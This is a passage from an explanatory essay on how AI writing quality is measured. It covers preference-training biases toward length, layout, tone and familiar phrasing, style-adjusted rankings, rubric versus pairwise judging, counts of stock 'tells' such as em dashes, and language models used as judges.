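Next they used these reward models to train Llama 3 8B by direct preference optimisation. The model already used bold type and lists heavily, and it used both more often after training, even with the reward model whose data had been stripped of all examples of either.

Tone can have a similar effect. Arena used a language model to label the tone of the answers its users voted on, from very negative to very positive. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very positive answers beat them 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. On this evidence, the chatty answer about stale bread would start with an advantage over the plain one.

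### Familiar wording

Familiarity is harder to see than a bulleted list, but the probability a base model assigns to a text is a rough measure of it, because conventional phrasing gets a high probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Verbalized Sampling* to describe what they call typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer text that resembles what they have read before. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge statements to be truer when they are easy to understand.

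Leaving out random error, their model of the reward for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the base model gives it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. To estimate $\alpha$, they used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

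Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A garbled sentence is improbable as well as unhelpful, and a clear explanation often uses common words. Some of what the formula measures as bias is probably a reasonable preference for clarity.

Whatever its source, training amplifies the preference. When answers are equally useful, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ raises the base model's probabilities to the power

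$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a base model knows four equally funny jokes about coffee:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| After training, $\gamma = 2$ | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| After training, $\gamma = 5$ | 79% | 19% | 2% | under 0.1% |

No reader needs to prefer joke A strongly. With nothing else to separate the jokes, a slight preference decides. (The estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into this formula, because it comes from probabilities per token and the formula uses those of whole answers.)

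The trained model can often still produce the other jokes. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model to name an American state, it chose California 95% of the time. When they asked for several answers with a probability for each, the proportions were close to those in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, this kind of request made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. One model had opened three stories about a bear the same way, with an old bear ambling through mist or forest. With the new request, it wrote about a bear who worked as a tax accountant in Seattle.

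Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the frequency of individual words. They gave the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each write the rest. The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used all but one of these more often than the human authors did.

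To test whether raters like such words, they selected 30 pairs of model-written abstracts. The two versions in each pair were closely matched in length, but one had many of these words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that often labels preference data. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words.

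Juzek and Ward call this a highly significant preference, but their test treats every choice as independent, even though each participant judged up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and abstracts. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 49.3% to 55.5% and includes 50%, which would mean no preference. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", the most overused word, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. This counts somewhat against the theory that raters' taste made the word common, although readers may have grown tired of it.

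Example replies used in training could also spread a word, even if nobody prefers it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), about models' overuse of the "not X but Y" construction, names human feedback as the most likely cause but notes that this is an inference, because it includes no comparison with a base model. The cause matters because a developer can delete stories from the training data more easily than it can change what raters like.

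### Three readers and a safe review

So far, readers have shared a taste for something superficial. A preference score can also favour bland prose when every reader has strong and interesting tastes, provided that those tastes differ. Suppose three readers score four reviews of the same restaurant out of 10:

| Reader | Clipped and dry | Lush | Comic | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
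| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The safe review has the best average, although it is nobody's favourite, and it beats each of the others by two votes to one. Pairwise choices make this bias towards the safe review worse because they ignore how strongly readers feel. If all three readers gave it only a 4, it would have the lowest average of the four but would still win every comparison by the same margin.

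Training then magnifies the result. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.1 for direct preference optimisation. With that penalty, the best policy multiplies the safe style's odds against each of the others by $e^{0.69/0.1}$, or about 1,000. A model that began by using the four styles equally often would end up using the safe one 99.7% of the time.

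Each reader's average score rises from 5.25 to almost 6, which is progress by the developer's measure. But a model could have scored 9 by letting each reader choose the style.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) links the loss of variety to preference data and to differences between annotators, and notes that such effects persist as the data grows. It also warns that some models vary too much for their task, so the loss isn't inevitable. None of the studies here separates the effect of averaging tastes from that of a shared liking for familiar text. Separating them would be difficult because text that offends nobody is usually also the most conventional.

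### Story continuations at four stages of training

If raters' preferences make prose more uniform, most of the change should come during preference training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Narrative Flattening* with four versions of Olmo 32B: the base model and the model after each later stage of training, which were fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They cut off human-written stories at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had each version write five continuations from each point. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 by writers responding to prompts in workshops, and 100 from a website where anyone can publish.

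They measured theme by how evenly a story moves from one sentence to the next. A program represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers and calculates the distance to the following sentence. A story that dwells on a kitchen for a page and then jumps to a funeral has very uneven steps. Another program represents style in a similar way. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

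| | Human | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic steps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variety of style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Fine-tuning and preference training each removed about the same amount of thematic unevenness. Most of the fall in stylistic variety between stories came with fine-tuning, but the set-up changed at the same stage: the base model continued the text directly, while the later versions received an instruction in chat format. Among the five continuations of the same opening, variety fell to 83% of the base model's level after fine-tuning and to around 40% after preference training. So fine-tuning seems to have given the model a more uniform style across stories, and preference training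 made it much more likely to continue a given story the same way each time.

The emotions in the stories changed too. A program labelled 20% of the sentences in the edited human stories as conflict, 21% as surprise or curiosity, and 29% as neutral. For the base model, conflict made up 47% and surprise or curiosity 33%. By the last stage of training, these had fallen to 7.5% and 13%, while neutral sentences had risen to 45%. Training corrected the base model's excess of conflict and surprise or curiosity, but went well past the human levels.

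Li and colleagues say that each successive stage narrows the writing, but their own figures show that the last stage, verifiable rewards, left theme and style almost unchanged. That result counts against Friedman's claim that such rewards flatten prose, at least for this model, and gives more reason to examine the example replies and the preferences.

The final model also wrote in much the same style whatever text it was continuing. A measure of stylistic difference between the three sources reached 0.61 for the human texts and no more than 0.01 for the model's. *New Yorker* stories lost the most because they started furthest from the model's usual style. Base and Instruct versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models showed similar falls in emotion and thematic unevenness, but lost stylistic variety less consistently. No readers judged the continuations, so the study doesn't show whether people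 enjoyed the later ones less.

### Minimal edits to human essays

The same uniformity can spread to text that people wrote themselves. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to making only the necessary corrections.

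On a map of the essays' meaning, the students' revisions moved essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in one direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. With that instruction, the models still increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while students typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. Cutting so many pronouns makes an essay less personal, because "I" and "we" are the first words a model removes when it turns an anecdote into a general statement.

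Sometimes the argument changed as well. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the conclusion, so the sentence no longer made sense.

The map has only two dimensions, which can make movements look more alike than they are. The essays are also all on one topic. The expert's comments might have led the models to make larger changes than a minimal edit allows, although emotional language shifted even more when the models did not receive the comments. The study compares finished models, so it can't show which training stage is responsible for the changes.

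A separate experiment with 100 people suggests why ordinary ratings might miss the problem. Participants wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and some could use GPT-4o mini. Those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote without it.

### Adjusting a ranking for length and layout

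An evaluator who can't stop readers from noticing length can estimate its influence and subtract it. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group then running Chatbot Arena, did this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds that answer A beats answer B become

$$(a - b) + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two models' ratings, and the $z$ terms are differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each difference is relative to the total, $(A-B)/(A+B)$, before rescaling. An extra 20 tokens therefore count for a lot when one answer has 20 and the other 40, but for little when they have 500 and 520. The computer estimates the $\gamma$ coefficients together with the ratings.

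Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the rescaling gives each difference a standard deviation of 1, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win 56% of votes against an equally good one. Adjusting for all four moved GPT-4o mini from 6th down to 11th, Grok-2 mini from 6th down to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th. Layout mattered more for some models than its small coefficients suggest, since adjusting for layout alone moved Claude 3 Opus up to 8th, while adjusting for length alone moved it to 14th.

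For a developer whose new model wins 60% of comparisons, the calculation could go like this:

1. Convert the win rate to log-odds: $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$.
2. Measure the difference in length. Say the new model's answers are longer by 1.2 standard deviations on average.
3. Multiply by the length coefficient, here 0.25, which gives 0.3.
4. Subtract: $0.405 - 0.3 = 0.105$.
5. Convert back: $1/(1+e^{-0.105})$, or about 53%.

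The lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 18. With only 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for the adjusted win rate runs from about 43% to 62%, even if the length coefficient is exactly right. That interval includes 50%, so the developer can no longer say that the new model is better.

Estimating the coefficient requires pairs in which the difference in length varies. If the new model's answers were always longer by the same proportion, no regression on those 100 comparisons could separate the effect of length from everything else about the model. The developer would have to use a coefficient estimated from other models or collect more varied answers.

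*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar correction to a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline. The paper uses a regression with terms for the model, length and the difficulty of the request, and sets the length term to zero to predict the win rate at equal lengths. Before the correction, the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

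The correction also raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust its own ranking for length, and its voters also favoured long answers. The correction presumably brought the test closer to their votes because GPT-4 Turbo's judgements had favoured long answers even more.

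### When length and layout are part of the quality

Readers may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. A recipe that gives the oven temperature is longer than one that doesn't, and numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking. If better models also tend to include more useful detail, controlling for length in a regression will remove some of the credit they deserve for it. LMSYS acknowledges this, and Singhal and colleagues accept that length can reflect real information.

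If half of the 0.3 in the worked example came from useful content, the right adjustment is 0.15, and the new model's win rate should be about 56%. Votes alone can't establish that share, so the evaluator should publish the raw and adjusted figures together. For a limerick or a 200-word product description, setting the length in the prompt avoids much of the difficulty.

An experiment can separate these effects better than a regression can. An editor could prepare a long and a short version of the same answer, with the same facts, and the evaluator could randomly assign one to each reader. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' pairs with and without bold type work this way for layout. Length is harder to isolate, because an editor who cuts an answer by a third usually improves or damages something else.

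The term "style" also causes difficulty, because LMSYS uses it to mean length and layout, which it aimed to separate from substance. Someone evaluating prose style wants to remove the effects of length and layout but keep those of word choice, rhythm and tone. Arena later added emojis and tone to the adjustment, which moved Grok-3 down the ranking and Claude 3.7 up. That may suit a ranking of factual answers, but in a ranking of writing it could discount the warmth that made readers prefer a condolence letter.

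Adjusting for familiarity is riskier still. An evaluator could add the base model's probability for each text as another term, so that conventional phrasing no longer earned extra votes. But training on the adjusted score might lead a model to use more improbable word combinations, and Clark and colleagues found that recent models already use too many.

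## Scoring one text at a time with criteria and feature counts

Pairwise comparison shows which text readers prefer, but a model's rating depends on which models it is compared with. To find out what is wrong with a text, or whether all models have got worse since last year, an evaluator needs to score each text separately. Readers can do this with a rubric, or a program can count features such as stock phrases.

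### Writing a rubric

A criterion is easiest to apply if it asks about one thing that a reader can point to in the text. "Includes sounds and smells" does this, but "vivid and well organised" asks about two things and leaves each reader to decide what counts as vivid. The author of the rubric gives each criterion a weight, and the score out of 100 is

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

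where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i$, from 0 to 1, is how far the text meets it. Some rubrics also deduct points for faults such as invented facts.

Suppose the task is to describe a fish market at dawn in a paragraph of about 300 words:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Has 270 to 330 words | 1 |
| Gives the time of day in the first sentence | 1 |
| Includes sounds and smells | 3 |
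| Shows people at work | 2 |
| Has a sentence under 8 words and one over 20 | 1 |
| Avoids stock phrases such as "hustle and bustle" | 2 |

Here is the start of one invented paragraph:

> The market opens at five in the morning. The air is cold and smells of fish. Men in white coats carry boxes of cod and mackerel from the lorries to the stalls, and they call out to each other as they work. The floor is wet.

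And of another:

> By five the cod are already laid out in rows, mouths open, like a choir that has lost its place. Somebody is hosing yesterday off the floor. A porter with a cigarette behind each ear is shouting that the halibut was swimming on Tuesday, and a hotel buyer, who can smell it, asks which Tuesday.

If both continue in the same way to about 300 words, both score 100. But the first is duller, because it contains only what anyone would expect in a fish market.

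The evaluator could add a criterion such as "contains a detail that surprises the reader". This would distinguish the two paragraphs, but readers would disagree about what is surprising, much as they disagree about quality. Criteria that everyone applies the same way tend to miss what makes writing good, and readers disagree about how to apply broader ones. Surge AI makes a similar objection, using the example of a poem that earns full marks for being a poem, having eight lines and being about the moon.

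Adding up the points also hides what went wrong. A fish-market paragraph with no sounds or smells would score 70, the same as one that is 100 words too long and contains a stock phrase.

### Thirty legal tasks judged both ways

Yang and colleagues compared rubrics with pairwise judgements in *JudgmentBench* (May 2026). They used 30 legal tasks, such as rewriting an indemnification clause to favour the client, from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

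To compare the methods, the researchers needed texts whose quality ranking they knew in advance, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions of each document. The prompt set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, to the same level.

The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements.

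| | Pairs | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

With three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers a task's rank correlation from 1 to 0.5. Guessing would average 0, so the rubrics did only slightly better than chance. (For the second row, the researchers compared the rubric scores of two documents and counted ties as half.)

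Pairwise comparison did well overall because it pooled many judgements, each of which was right only 66.9% of the time. The lawyers judged each pair of levels about 17 times per task. If each judgement has that same chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubric scores much less because documents from different levels tied on a single criterion in about three quarters of comparisons.

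However, the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have chosen the better one more often than any of the lawyers did. To test the effect of length, 12 of the lawyers returned and made 300 further comparisons, each based on a pair they had judged before. The excellent document stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent document by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,200 words and the weaker one 800, the new version had about 1,600. The lawyers chose the excellent document in 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3%.

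Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length with a simple model, in percentage points:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Here $L$ is the advantage from being longer and $Q$ is the advantage from everything else. The solution is $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$, so an excellent document would win about 57% of the time against a weaker one of equal length. Length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent document's original advantage, although the 95% interval for the share due to everything else is wide, from 6% to 57%.

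A win rate of 57% is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, but the comparison is rough. Nobody scored the reversed pairs against the rubrics, and the rubric result may also have benefited from length. Length may be part of the quality here, because a longer analysis can cover more of the client's risks. If some of the people comparing pairs used length as a shortcut, that would help explain why pairs took less than half the time.

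The study is also limited to American legal work, where a missed exception matters more than an awkward sentence. It used Harvey's existing rubrics, and others might have detected the six qualities better. Prompting also made all six rise and fall together, whereas a real draft may be thorough but unclear. For evaluating prose, the study gives some reason to try comparing pairs of texts first, provided they are of similar length.

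### Why evaluators still use rubrics

A rubric can show a developer what to fix, for example that 70% of a model's letters fail to state their purpose in the first paragraph. Anyone who disagrees with a score can look up the criterion and the passage behind it, which is harder to do with a rating fitted to thousands of votes. Yang and colleagues agree that rubrics are useful for diagnosis, even where they rank texts badly.

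A rubric is also reusable, because readers can score a new model's texts without comparing them with other models' texts. This works only if readers apply the criteria consistently, but their overall impression of a text may affect their score on each criterion. A reader who enjoys a letter may also rate its structure generously.

An evaluator can combine pairwise comparison with criteria by asking readers why they preferred one text in each pair and turning the most common reasons into criteria. The criteria should predict readers' choices on new pairs. If they don't, either they describe something readers don't care about or readers can't explain their preferences.

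In many current writing benchmarks, a language model scores texts against a rubric. WritingBench, by Wu and colleagues (2025), has 1,239 tasks in Chinese and English, and a language model writes separate criteria for each one, so a contract and a speech can be judged by different criteria. But Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *HoWToBench* that a model left to balance the criteria may average them in one run and favour one in the next.

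Their own benchmark has 1,302 Chinese tasks in 12 genres. A model under test has to fill a gap in a text, expand an outline or write from a one-sentence description. A judge model sets the weights for each task before the scores are added up. Take an invented speech that gets 8 for language, 6 for logic and 7 for richness, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its content score is 7.1. For format it gets 10 for structure and 5 for headings, equally weighted, which makes 7.5, and its overall impression earns a 6. The final score weights each part by its number of criteria:

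$$\frac{3 \times 7.1 + 2 \times 7.5 + 1 \times 6}{6} = 7.05$$

The separate mark for overall impression allows for qualities that the other criteria miss. Across ten models, the benchmark's results correlated at up to 0.93 with human rankings. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.7 to 0.98. A method that ranks models well can also still misjudge many individual texts.

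The judges also see a reference text for each task. About a tenth of these references came from models, although Feng and colleagues describe the references as human-written and free of AI-generated content. Experts compared the originals with three models' versions, and in the 137 cases where they preferred a model's version, the researchers made it the new reference.

### Counting features

A program measures sentence-length variation, for example, by dividing the standard deviation of the sentence lengths by their average. A text with sentences of 5, 10, 15 and 30 words scores 0.62, while one with sentences of 14, 15, 15 and 16 words scores 0.05. Clark and colleagues also used counts of this kind to measure reading difficulties.

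Some features are visible only across many outputs. One email that opens with "Thanks for flagging this" is unremarkable, but a model that opens nine out of ten emails that way is repetitive. To detect this kind of repetition, an evaluator has to give the model the same task several times.

*SlopBench*, from the start-up Slashy, does this for 18 models from 2026. Each model attempted 112 everyday writing tasks up to ten times, producing 19,928 emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages. The benchmark combines four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score is worse:

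| Measure | Weight | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.35 | Running over the word limit in the task |
| Repeated openings | 0.30 | Starting several attempts at the same task with the same five words |
| Paragraph rhythm | 0.20 | Paragraph lengths that vary less than in human writing |
| Stock constructions | 0.15 | Using any of 17 constructions more often than people do |

Imagine a model writing emails. It exceeds the word limit by 5% on average, which gives a length score of 5. On average, 64% of its attempts at a task share the most common opening. With ten attempts, that share can't fall below 10%, so the score is $(0.64-0.10)/0.90$, or 60 out of 100. Its paragraph lengths have a standard deviation of 14 words, compared with 20 in human emails, so it scores 30 for rhythm. For each construction, the score is 0 at or below the human rate and rises to 100 at three times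 that rate. Suppose these average 40. The index is then

$$0.35 \times 5 + 0.30 \times 60 + 0.20 \times 30 + 0.15 \times 40 \approx 32$$

Essays and social posts have no measure of rhythm, because the human texts chosen for comparison had no usable paragraph breaks. For those, the other three weights are scaled up. The overall index is the average for the four kinds of writing. These are the two models with the highest scores and the one with the lowest:

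| Model | Length | Openings | Rhythm | Constructions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 4.7 | 91.2 | 6.1 | 43.2 | 40.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.8 | 65.8 | 6.9 | 35.5 | 35.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.0 | 32.2 | 12.6 | 35.5 | 21.1 |

Fable 5 and Kimi K2.6 have the same score for stock constructions, and most of the gap between their indexes comes from repeated openings. Fable 5 has the second-worst index, yet it came first in Surge's ranking by professional writers. Surge's judges also read fiction and poetry, but the two results probably differ more because the index measures repetition across attempts, which a reader who sees one email from each model can't notice.

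*SlopBench* uses hand-picked weights, so it also reports how the models rank under 500 other sets. None produced exactly the same order, although Mistral Large came last in 97% of them. Scores also varied with the kind of writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 13.5 for workplace messages and 40.4 for social posts. A few very long outputs can also distort an average. Three of DeepSeek's 1,120 outputs ran to more than 2,000 words when the task asked for 25 to 70. Its length score was 19.2, the worst of any model, but would have been 8.3 with a cap on the penalty for each output.

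The index's correlation with votes from visitors to the project's website was −0.12, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.37, which is too wide to show whether the index measures anything readers care about. People may not agree on what slop is, either. According to *SlopBench*, when annotators for *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (2025) decided whether texts were slop, the kappas between pairs of annotators ranged from −0.15 to 0.29.

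### Comparing counts with human writing

A count means little until the evaluator knows how often people use the same feature. In *SlopBench*, every model used em dashes at least twelve times as often as people did in any of the four kinds of writing. But the human texts were tweets, old blog posts, chat messages and emails from the energy company Enron, and people seldom typed em dashes in them. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared models' writing with 10,000 web articles by people. In that comparison, Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people did, and GPT-6 Astra used them 88% less often.

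*Artificial Epanorthosis* applies the same idea to the "not X but Y" construction, which orators have used since antiquity. It divides the models' rate by the human rate for the same kind of writing, so 1 means that they match. These are rates per 10,000 words for three Claude models together:

| Kind of writing | People | Models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
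| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

By these figures, the models overuse the construction in speeches and underuse it in informal answers, and a single average would not show either pattern. The essay argues for matching the human rate in each kind of writing instead of removing the construction. That seems sensible, because "not on Tuesday but on Wednesday" can be the clearest way to correct a mistake.

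These numbers are weak evidence. None of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for the study's seven comparisons, and the human speeches are mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The program that finds the construction also makes many mistakes. In a test on Italian text, 82% of the instances it flagged in models' writing were correct, but only 17% of those in human writing were. If the English version is equally inaccurate, the true ratio of models' use to humans' use in speeches would be about 11 instead of the reported 2.2. In informal answers it would be about 0.8, so the models would underuse the construction only slightly.

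### Why removing the tells isn't enough

Features that appear much more often in AI text than in human text are called tells. An editor can remove every one of them without improving what a sentence has to say. Take an invented example:

> In today's fast-paced world, breakfast isn't just a meal — it's a testament to self-care.

After the editor removes the stock opening, the "not X but Y" construction, the dash and the word "testament", it might read:

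> Breakfast is an important part of looking after yourself.

This is shorter and less irritating, but it still tells the reader nothing. The dull fish-market paragraph has no obvious tells either.

A GPT-5 story on NC Bench (2026), a website that tests models on fiction, shows that a text can pass most of the checks and still be strained. The site ran 30 checks and gave the story 86% overall, with full marks for avoiding clichés, "not X but Y" and overloaded description. Its sentence-length variation was 0.71, well above the target of 0.4. Yet when two old friends meet by chance in a London bar, one tells the other, "You look like you were born in a storm and decided to rent it." The story also has walls that hold the damp "like a secret it didn't want to share", a conversation that hiccoughs and a kettle that thinks about boiling.

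The instructions may have contributed to this, because they told GPT-5 to use fresh descriptions, active verbs and a mix of short and long sentences, which covered much of the checklist. The checks also penalised good writing. The story lost marks for words such as "familiar", "silence" and "warmth", and the check for technical jargon flagged a plain sentence about a woman in a doorway with a dripping red umbrella.

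Word lists can also miss a model's main faults, as NC Bench's evidently did with GPT-5.2. The model scored 61.7% on the benchmark's *AI-ism word frequency*, which measures how well models avoid words typical of AI, compared with an average of 31.8%. Yet Altman admitted that OpenAI had got the model's writing wrong.

Some checks do not separate features typical of AI from features that writing guides advise against. NC Bench, for example, penalises passive verbs, but Carnegie Mellon University's *is it human or is it ai* (February 2025) reported that GPT-4o used passives without a named agent half as often as people did. Cutting the remaining passives from GPT-4o's text might make it more direct, but would also make it less like human writing.

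### How lists go out of date

The same article reported that versions of ChatGPT used the word "tapestry" about 150 times as often as people. But by 2026, the typical model in *SlopBench* used neither "tapestry" nor "delve" more often than people did.

The Economist reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, in an article that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *How to spot AI writing*. The magazine gave versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok short summaries of its own articles and had them write the full pieces without using the web. It then compared the human and AI texts, which came to 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. To avoid mistaking its own habits for those of human writers in general, it also compared the AI texts with American journalism and popular novels.

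The Economist found that AI prose still differed from its own in words, punctuation, sentences and paragraphs, but that the models had stopped using the word "delve", a change it attributes partly to software updates. It also found the models' prose often formulaic and lacking in lucidity and elegance. This may be partly because the models had only short summaries to work from, without the interviews and figures that made the original articles specific.

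Graphite's study shows how quickly a list of tells goes out of date. Graphite had nine models write about the same topics as the 10,000 human articles and found nearly 13,000 tells, 65% of which were unique to one company's models. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two shared only 45% of the tells found in either. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

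Models can also lose their best-known tell and keep most of the others. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Opus 5.5 uses em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5. The total number of tells fell only from 2,666 to 2,548, and the phrase "can help you" became eight times as common. Druck suspects that developers target the famous tells, though the study can't establish this. He also told Franzen that the study doesn't measure quality.

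Which model writes more like people depends on the measure. Opus 5.5's overall word choice is closer to that of the human articles than Astra's is. But Astra is closer on "mannered prose", a model's rating of how far a text uses metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Astra scores 7.9 and Opus 5.5 scores 10.6, while people score 6.7.

Human writing also changes. Pew Research Center studied 490,000 English web pages and found that the frequency of a list of words associated with AI rose from about 12 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to about 26 a year later. AI presumably wrote some of these pages, but people may also pick up the words or start avoiding them. Druck remembers a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide.

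Lists also depend on the kind of writing. *Antislop* (2025) compared fiction-like text from 67 models with human writing. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the models, and phrases like "voice barely above a whisper" were among the 40 most overused phrases for 69%. A list of these would not help someone editing a bank's letters. The project also offers a tool that makes a model back up and try again whenever it starts to write a banned phrase, but the user still has to decide what to ban.

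Publishing the method along with the list is safer, so that others can make a new list for each model and kind of writing. An evaluator can collect human texts from before ChatGPT, have the new model write on the same topics, and look for words and constructions that the model uses at least twice as often as the human writers. Someone then has to read these in context, because a phrase that is common in AI text may also be the right one for the sentence.

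## Using a language model as the judge

Many writing benchmarks now use a language model instead of people to judge the writing, which saves time and money. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) put the cost of testing a chatbot on 1,000 requests with a model judge at about $25. By contrast, LMSYS's public ranking relied on people's votes on more than 10,000 requests per chatbot.

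A model judge saves more time when the texts are longer. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, used two models to rate 263,911 stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words on 14 criteria, producing about 7.4 million ratings. One person reading full-time at 240 words a minute would need about 55 years to read the stories once.

### Setting up a judge

Much of the work in setting up a model judge is writing the prompt. Liu and colleagues tell the model that it is a fiction editor and give it a whole story and one criterion, such as whether the pacing suits the events. The model has to point to specific passages, say what works and what to fix first, and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The prompt describes six of these scores. For example, a 10 means control good enough for publication, a 6 means that the skill is present but unreliable, and a 2 means that the intended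 effect is mostly lost.

The judge rates each of the 14 criteria in a separate request. If it rated them all together, a good first impression could raise every score. The drawback is that each story needs 14 requests instead of one.

A model writes one token at a time, so its reasons can affect its score only if it writes them first. Otherwise, it can only use them to justify a score it has already given. However, when Liu and colleagues trained three small models to write such reviews, the versions that reasoned at length first finished all 14 parts for only 85.9% to 90.9% of stories. In most of the failures, the model got stuck repeating itself. The versions trained without reasoning finished nearly all their reviews.

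The judge can also compare texts in pairs, but this takes more requests. With 20 models and 32 prompts, scoring every text takes 640 requests, while comparing every pair of models in both orders takes 12,160.

An evaluator with several judges can average their scores or go with the majority. Merging their written comments is riskier. Liu and colleagues used another model to merge two judges' comments on each criterion into one. A separate model then rated 91.2% of one judge's comments and 82.8% of the other's as faithful to the story, but only 72.9% of the merged comments.

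### How EQ-Bench ranks creative writing

EQ-Bench, a website that ranks language models with the help of model judges, has a creative writing leaderboard that uses both scores and pairs. Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3* outlines the method. In more detail, it works like this:

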